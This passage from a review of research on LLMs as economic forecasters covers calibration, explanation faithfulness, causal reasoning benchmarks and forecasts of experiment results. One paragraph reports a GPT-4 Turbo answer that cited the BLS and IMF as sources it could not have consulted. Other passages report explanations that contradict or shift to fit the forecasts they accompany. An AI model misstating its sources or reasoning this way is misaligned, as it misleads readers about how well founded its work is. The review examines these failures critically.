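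For each forecast, the researchers found the ten most similar past questions and classified the model's memory of each as correct, correct with some wrong details, wrong, or missing. They then used a regression to relate the share in each group to the forecast's loss. Each additional wrong memory among the ten, in place of a partly correct one, was associated with a loss about 0.02 higher. For an additional missing memory, the loss was only 0.007 higher. Fully correct memories made no detectable difference compared with partly correct ones.

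The paper calls the wrong memories "confident", meaning only that the model named an outcome instead of answering that it did not remember. The model's stated probabilities in those cases were closer to 50% than when its memory was correct, so they gave some indication that the memory was unreliable.

Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that false memories are the main reason LLMs disagree with markets. Their data show only an association, and they acknowledge that thin coverage of a topic in the training data could cause both false memories and poor forecasts. In their introduction, they also cite Prophet Arena as showing that LLMs are less well calibrated than markets, but the calibration errors in the table above show the opposite.

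There is a further problem with using prices to judge open questions. A market price is not the outcome. If $q$ is the true probability of an event and a model gives $p$, its expected Brier score is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The second part is unavoidable, so the squared distance from $q$ is a good measure of error. Measuring the distance from the market price instead works only if the price equals $q$. Suppose the price implies 30%, the model gives 70% and the event happens. The model's distance from the price counts against it, although its Brier score is 0.09 and the market's is 0.49. Some of the questions run until 2030, and their prices may be less reliable because traders who correct a mistake have to tie up their money until the question is settled.

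### Doubt in words and in numbers

People often read an LLM's forecast as prose, with the uncertainty expressed in words such as "likely" and "plausible". In an example from Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.1 forecast Montreal's 2027 population and added an unrequested "plausible range", but gave no probability that the range would contain the true figure. When the two models mentioned earlier chose their own confidence level, their ranges contained about two thirds of the answers, so a reader who takes a "plausible range" as nearly certain to contain the answer would be wrong about one time in three.

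A model's explanation can also conflict with its forecast. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them, "adding downside uncertainty". But its forecasts followed the trend, and their medians were about seven million times too high. A reader who saw only the explanation would have thought that the forecast allowed for a sudden end to the inflation. When Merrill and colleagues asked models directly about the hyperinflation episodes, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. But telling the models what kind of data they were forecasting did not improve the results for hyperinflation.

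Some cautious language gives no information about how uncertain a forecast is. In the sample answer from GPT-4 Turbo that Alam and colleagues published, the model forecast inflation to one decimal place for each of the next 12 months and noted that the estimates were "subject to change", which is true of every forecast. The answer also listed the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the International Monetary Fund among its sources, because the prompt had asked for sources. The model had no web access and could not have consulted either when it made the forecast, so the list makes the forecast look better researched than it was.

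A good explanation is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. Garavito-Acosta and colleagues report that their models consistently identified the relevant causes of Colombian inflation, but they reported this before anyone could know whether the forecasts were accurate. Xu and colleagues point out that an LLM agent can reach a conclusion its own reasoning does not support, and that this is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the right answer yet.

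To test whether explanations make readers too confident, which accuracy scores don't measure, an experiment could show two groups the same inflation forecasts, with explanations for only one group, and ask both for the ranges they consider 80% likely. If the group with explanations gave narrower ranges that contained fewer of the eventual outcomes, the explanations would have made the forecasts seem more certain than they were.

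## Do they understand the economics they forecast?

A model can forecast accurately and explain its forecasts plausibly without understanding the economy. For example, it can learn that share prices tend to fall before recessions without learning why. Understanding is hard to define, but researchers should be able to test for signs of it. A forecaster who understands the economy should change a forecast sensibly when an input changes, know whether a policy raises or lowers an outcome in a given setting, and predict roughly how large the effect will be. The reasons the forecaster gives should also be the ones that produced the forecast.

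### Changing the inputs

In *The Economic Logic of Large Language Models*, Czasonis, Song and Turkington (2024), who work at the financial company State Street, examined how LLMs connect economic growth to five other variables: interest rates, inflation, government spending, stock returns and the gap between 10-year and 1-year government bond yields. Their prompt described each of the five as low, medium or high and asked whether growth in the same period was positive or negative. They gave all 243 combinations to Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, ten times each and averaged the answers, counting "positive" as +1 and "negative" as −1.

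To isolate one variable, they set it to a level $v$ in each of the $N$ quarters of their US data, left the other four variables as they were, and averaged the model's answers:

$$\bar{f}_k(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v,\, x_{i,-k})$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer and $x_{i,-k}$ is the variables other than $k$ in quarter $i$. Moving stock returns from low to high raised the average answer by 1.4. The same change in inflation lowered it by 1.0, and in interest rates by 0.5. All three directions make economic sense.

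The researchers compared this pattern with two statistical models, a logistic regression and a random forest, fitted to US data from 1955 to 2024. Mistral mostly matched both on the effect of each variable alone, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.66 for the straight-line effects. The correlations were close to zero for how pairs of variables combine. For example, Mistral treated high inflation as especially bad when stock returns were moderate.

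They then used the same prompt to infer the direction of growth in 176 actual quarters, from 1980 to early 2024. The statistical models could use only data from earlier quarters.

| Model | Correct | Growth was positive after "positive" | Growth was positive after "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 93% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 90% | 83% |
| Random forest | 67% | 89% | 85% |

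Always answering "positive" would have been right about 88% of the time, because the US economy shrank in only 21 of these quarters. The statistical models' scores are also artificially low, because the researchers made them predict contractions as often as Mistral did. The last two columns are therefore more informative. Contractions were about three times as common after Mistral answered "negative" as after it answered "positive", and Mistral was the only model for which this difference was statistically significant. But most of its "negative" answers were false alarms, and it answered "positive" for both quarters of the 2020 contraction, when none of its five inputs could indicate a pandemic.

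Since the prompt named no date or country, Mistral could hardly have recalled the growth figure for a particular quarter. But it could still have benefited from hindsight, because its training text described the recessions of 1980 to 2023 and it may have learned from them how inflation and share prices relate to growth. The statistical models had to predict 1980 without data from those recessions. The test is therefore good evidence that Mistral's responses are sensible, but weaker evidence that it reasons better than a regression.

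### Getting the direction of an effect right

Guo and Yang's *EconNLI* (2024) was an early test of how well language models reason about economic events. It had open and commercial models, including some specialized in finance, judge whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference) and generate text about the events. Guo and Yang called the models' economic reasoning "far from perfect". Those models are now old, and tests of this kind usually leave out where and when an event happens.

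The effect of an economic change often depends on the setting. For example, a higher minimum wage may reduce employment in one labor market but not in another. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models handle this problem, using 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers published in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the reported effect, which can be positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant.

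In the most revealing task, the model must predict a study's result from the finding of a related study in another setting. For example, one question gives the effect of a larger subsidy on insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and the model has to predict the effect on take-up in CommCare, a subsidized American insurance exchange. The table shows the average accuracy of 19 models on 415 such pairs, with and without an example.

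| Information about another study | The two related studies agree (291 pairs) | The two related studies differ (124 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 56% |
| An unrelated finding | 79% | 52% |
| The related finding | 88% | 44% |

A related finding raised the models' accuracy when it pointed to the right answer and lowered it otherwise. The unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about four points in both columns, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the pattern. The models relied too much on the example and too little on the differences between the settings. Always copying the example would have been right for 70% of pairs, close to the models' average of 75%.

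Accuracy varied widely around that average, though. When the two studies disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and GPT-5.2 48%. Some of the other models were far smaller, including one with only a billion parameters. Carrying a finding over to the wrong setting is therefore a common weakness of LLMs, but not an inherent one.

Models were also poor at predicting when a study would find no statistically significant effect. They identified 78% of positive effects and 64% of negative ones, but only 19% of those that were not significant. Some of these questions may be unfair, because significance depends partly on the number of people in the study. A model could understand the economics and still choose the wrong category.

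Remembering the papers seems to have played a small part in the models' accuracy. On 101 pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025, average accuracy was 72%, compared with 75% in the main test. In a separate check, the commercial models could name the paper behind a question about 23% of the time, but naming it had no reliable connection with answering correctly.

Three economists also answered a few of the questions. When the studies disagreed, the economists were right 47% of the time, against 36% for the commercial models on the same questions. When the researchers deliberately gave a false result as the example, the economists were right 23% of the time and the commercial models 50%. Each economist answered only ten questions per task, which is too few to rank people against models, but the results show that the tasks are hard for economists too.

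### A lean toward intervention

Economists who favor government intervention and those who favor free markets often expect the same policy to have different effects. In a follow-up study, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for such disagreements in the same collection of findings. Without seeing the results, four LLMs labeled what each side would expect. This process identified 1,056 findings on which the two sides would disagree. The results matched the pro-intervention expectation in 507 of them and the pro-market one in 371.

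Of 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate on questions where the evidence favored intervention than on those where it favored the market. On average, the models got 70% of the first group right and 60% of the second. The gap was 20 points for health care and one point for trade. Two recent Claude models were slightly more accurate when the evidence favored the market.

The gap is not in itself proof of ideological bias. Among the findings that matched one side or the other, 58% favored intervention. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest in that 58-to-42 proportion. It would score

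$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.58 \approx 0.70 \qquad 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.42 \approx 0.60$$

which is almost exactly what the models scored. A model that has correctly learned which side the literature tends to support would therefore show the same gap.

A second measure avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues took the number of wrong answers that matched the pro-intervention view, subtracted the number that matched the pro-market view, and divided by all wrong answers. The guessing model above would score zero. The commercial models averaged 2.3% and the open ones 7.3%, so they still lean toward intervention, but much less than it appeared from the ten-point gap. Anyone asking how a minimum wage increase would affect employment should still check whether different models give different forecasts.

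### Assessing reports on real economies

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly reviews its member countries' economies and publishes a report on each. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) gave several GPT models 543 of these reports, from 2016 to 2024. The models rated from 1 to 4 how well each report analyzed the risks, the policy response and macrofinancial links, which are links between the financial system and the rest of the economy, such as bank losses that reduce lending. They also answered 40 yes-or-no questions. IMF economists had answered the same questions.

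With the original prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the economists on whether a 2024 report deserved a high rating (3 or above) in 59% of cases. With GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5 and a revised prompt, agreement rose to 71–75%. The new prompt included examples of economists' ratings and reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the better models alone. The published figures for o1, the most accurate model, imply that economists rated about 55% of the reports highly, so a model that always answered "high" would have agreed with them about 55% of the time.

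The models agreed with the economists on 76–81% of the yes-or-no questions. They did best on factual questions and worse on open-ended ones. They also gave fewer low ratings than the economists. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the models may give credit for mentioning a topic without judging how well the report analyzes it, or that training models to be helpful discourages criticism. The economists may also have graded reports against one another, while each model saw only one report at a time.

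The models' justifications usually referred to the text correctly but sometimes missed the point of the question. When asked whether a report covered financial policies beyond a given list, the models often answered yes because it mentioned cryptocurrency rules or deposit insurance. The economists generally did not consider such mentions substantive. The task tested reading and professional judgment rather than forecasting, but it showed that a model can find the relevant passage and still misjudge its importance. That also matters when an agent bases a forecast on what it has read.

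### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest evidence that LLMs can predict the effects of economic interventions comes from experiments whose results became public after the models' training text ended. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used pre-registrations, the plans that researchers file before they have results. These plans describe who will receive the intervention, what the researchers will measure and often how they will analyze it. The study covers 39 papers from 2026, on subjects such as AI tutoring, help for job seekers and school phone bans. All but two of the papers used randomized designs.

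Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model saw the finished papers. One question asks how much a set of minimum order values would change the probability that a visitor to an online shop buys something. The models produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching result in the papers. Of the 3,068 usable questions, 1,459 from 36 papers passed checks that the question and the published result measured the same thing.

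The forecasting models received the plan and the questions, with no web access. To compare effects on test scores, sales and other outcomes, Vivalt divided each by the outcome's standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table gives the mean squared error for two groups of papers. A model appears for a group only if those papers came out after the model's stated cutoff.

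| Forecaster | Papers since January (36) | Papers since May (21) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0398 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0323 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0327 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0745 | 0.0348 |
| Always zero | 0.0856 | 0.0400 |

Every model beat both benchmarks. On the papers since May, Astra's squared error was 39% lower than the error from always predicting the other papers' average effect. Astra could not have done this by predicting a similarly small effect for every intervention, so it had to distinguish which interventions would work better than others.

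GPT-5.1 was clearly the weakest, but the newer models were close together. When Vivalt repeated the requests, Fable 5's squared error on papers since February fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296, a change about as large as most of the differences among the newer models in the table. Newer models seem to forecast better than older ones, but these data aren't enough to rank the most recent.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. A published effect $\hat{\tau}$ differs from the true effect $\tau$ by chance, so a forecast $f$ has an expected squared error of

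$$(f - \tau)^2 + SE^2$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of the published estimate. After Vivalt subtracted the second term, Astra's squared error fell to 0.0145.

Whether LLMs beat experts at this task remains untested, as the paper does not compare the models with people forecasting the same experiments. Vivalt's earlier research with DellaVigna found that human forecasts of research results are informative but have systematic errors. The closest substitute for an expert here is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of past studies of the same intervention. In an older collection of development studies, predicting each study from the others gave a median error of 0.093. Astra's error was lower, but the older collection had larger effects, and after adjusting for this the difference was no longer statistically significant.

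The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six, 80% intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results, while GPT-5.1's contained 65%. Errors tended to be larger when the intervals were wider. Coverage was much better than in the test based on news reports, perhaps because effects measured in standard deviations rarely fall outside a narrow range.

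Experiments with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. Vivalt concludes that fuller descriptions could improve forecasts. However, the relationship varied between models, and researchers who write long plans may also run more predictable studies. Giving a model full and shortened versions of the same plans would show whether the extra detail itself improves forecasts.

To guard against leaked results, Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in places such as seminar abstracts, slides or news articles. Each model still beat the average effect after Vivalt removed the half of the papers that model had forecast most accurately, where any leaks would most likely be. Without the papers whose plans contained pilot results, Astra's squared error was 0.023, still well below the benchmark's 0.038.

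The contrast with *EconCausal*, where models rarely predicted a null result, may come from the form of the question. A model that has to choose a category tends to choose a direction, while one that gives a number can answer close to zero, such as 0.02. Neither test shows how the models reach their answers, which could be by reasoning about incentives or by recalling how similar interventions turned out. The experimental results also may not carry over to forecasts for the whole economy, because an experiment on job seekers holds the rest of the economy fixed, while a change in interest rates affects everyone at once.

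### Policy choices in simulated economies

Nobody can rerun a national economy with a different interest rate, but a simulator can. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, connected a small language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to six simulated economies. The model sees the state of the economy, chooses a policy action within set limits, and then sees what happens. A model's score depends on the results, however persuasive its reasoning is. The simulator calculates a loss over the next $H$ periods:

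$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(y_{t+h,j} - y_j^{*})^2$$

Here $y_{t+h,j}$ is a variable such as inflation, $y_j^{*}$ is its target and $w_j$ is its weight. Dubey and colleagues plan to train the model on these scores and then test it in a simulator it was not trained on. Success there would suggest that it had learned something more general than one set of equations.

The paper does not yet have results for the model's choices, and those cells in its tables are marked "TBD". When the researchers chose the actions themselves, a large interest rate cut in a simulated recession raised the loss from 216 to 248. The cut may still have been a good choice, because it added to the loss immediately and its benefits may have come after the scoring period ended. A low score could therefore reflect the length of the scoring period, $H$, and the weights rather than poor economic judgment.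 Even a high score would show only that the model can steer an economy that follows the simulator's equations.

### Do the stated reasons produce the number?

An explanation is faithful if the considerations it mentions affected the answer. It can be good economics without being faithful. In the test of 2021 inflation personas, for instance, one persona's explanation described the money-supply figure as a warning, while the other's described the same figure as unimportant.

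Some researchers, including Eliseev and Seleznev, prompt the model to give its explanation before the number, so the reasoning can influence the forecast. In a sample explanation, the model cited a rule from the 1990s: when growth is above its trend of about 3% and inflation is above roughly 2% to 2.5%, the Federal Reserve's next move is usually up. But in the fake date tests, forecasts from identical statistics often changed with the date, so the models must have used more than growth and inflation.

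Inconsistencies between an explanation and an answer are easier to find. For *EconCausal*, Lee and colleagues used another LLM to classify the errors in five models' short explanations. When a false example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new explanation conflicted with the new answer in 13.6% of cases, compared with 2.2% when the answer stayed correct. The explanation usually changed to fit the wrong answer, so a reader who checked only whether the two agreed would miss most of these errors.

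Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) does this with Google's small Gemma 2 9B model as it processes *Wall Street Journal* articles and predicts their effect on 14 economic variables. The articles are the same for every variable, so differences in activity show how the model's focus shifts between, say, inflation and unemployment. For 13 of the 14 variables, the forecasts' correlations with human surveys were broadly similar to those Bybee found with GPT-3.5. Internal activity is harder to fake than a written explanation, but an active concept may not determine the forecast. To test whether it does, researchers have to strengthen or weaken the concept and see whether the forecast changes.

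Anyone who can edit the prompt can run a simpler version of that test. If a model attributes its inflation forecast to oil prices, they can change only the oil price. If the forecast stays the same, it probably wasn't based on oil prices. The State Street method does this systematically, and its results could be compared with the reasons the model gives. Without such a test, nobody can tell which news caused a revision such as GPT-5's in April 2026. No study appears to have measured how often LLMs' explanations of macroeconomic forecasts are faithful.

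### Whether a forecaster needs to understand

There is a good case that a model doesn't need to understand economics to make useful forecasts. An autoregression contains no economics, yet more elaborate models often fail to beat it. A central bank forecasting next month's inflation can judge a model by its errors, as long as the record is long enough and free of hindsight. A charity choosing which program to test could use forecasts like those in Vivalt's study without knowing how the model produced them.

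The reply is that a record of past errors is a good guide only while the economy keeps working in the same way. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a change in policy can alter the very patterns a forecaster relies on, because people adjust to it. Suppose unemployment, in percent, follows

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^{e})$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^{e}$ is the inflation people expect. For years, people expect 2% and inflation varies a little around that. A forecaster will learn that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. If the government then holds inflation at 5%, the learned pattern predicts unemployment of 3.5%. But once people expect 5%, the last term is zero and unemployment returns to 5%. The forecaster's past accuracy would have given no warning.

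Even a model that knows the theory can forecast badly, because the theory may be wrong. Training on a simulated economy helped one transformer forecast US data, but that does not show that it would handle a new policy regime. LLMs have one advantage over purely statistical models because they can read about a policy change before it affects the data. The *EconCausal* results suggest that many LLMs would then rely too heavily on what happened elsewhere, though the best did so much less.

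Understanding therefore matters little for a nowcast made a week before the release, when most of the relevant data are already out, but far more when a finance ministry asks what a new tax would do, since the past may contain no close equivalent. To test models on such questions, researchers could record the models' forecasts when a government announces a major policy, along with their predictions of the policy's effects on prices, jobs and spending, and later compare them with careful estimates of what the policy did.
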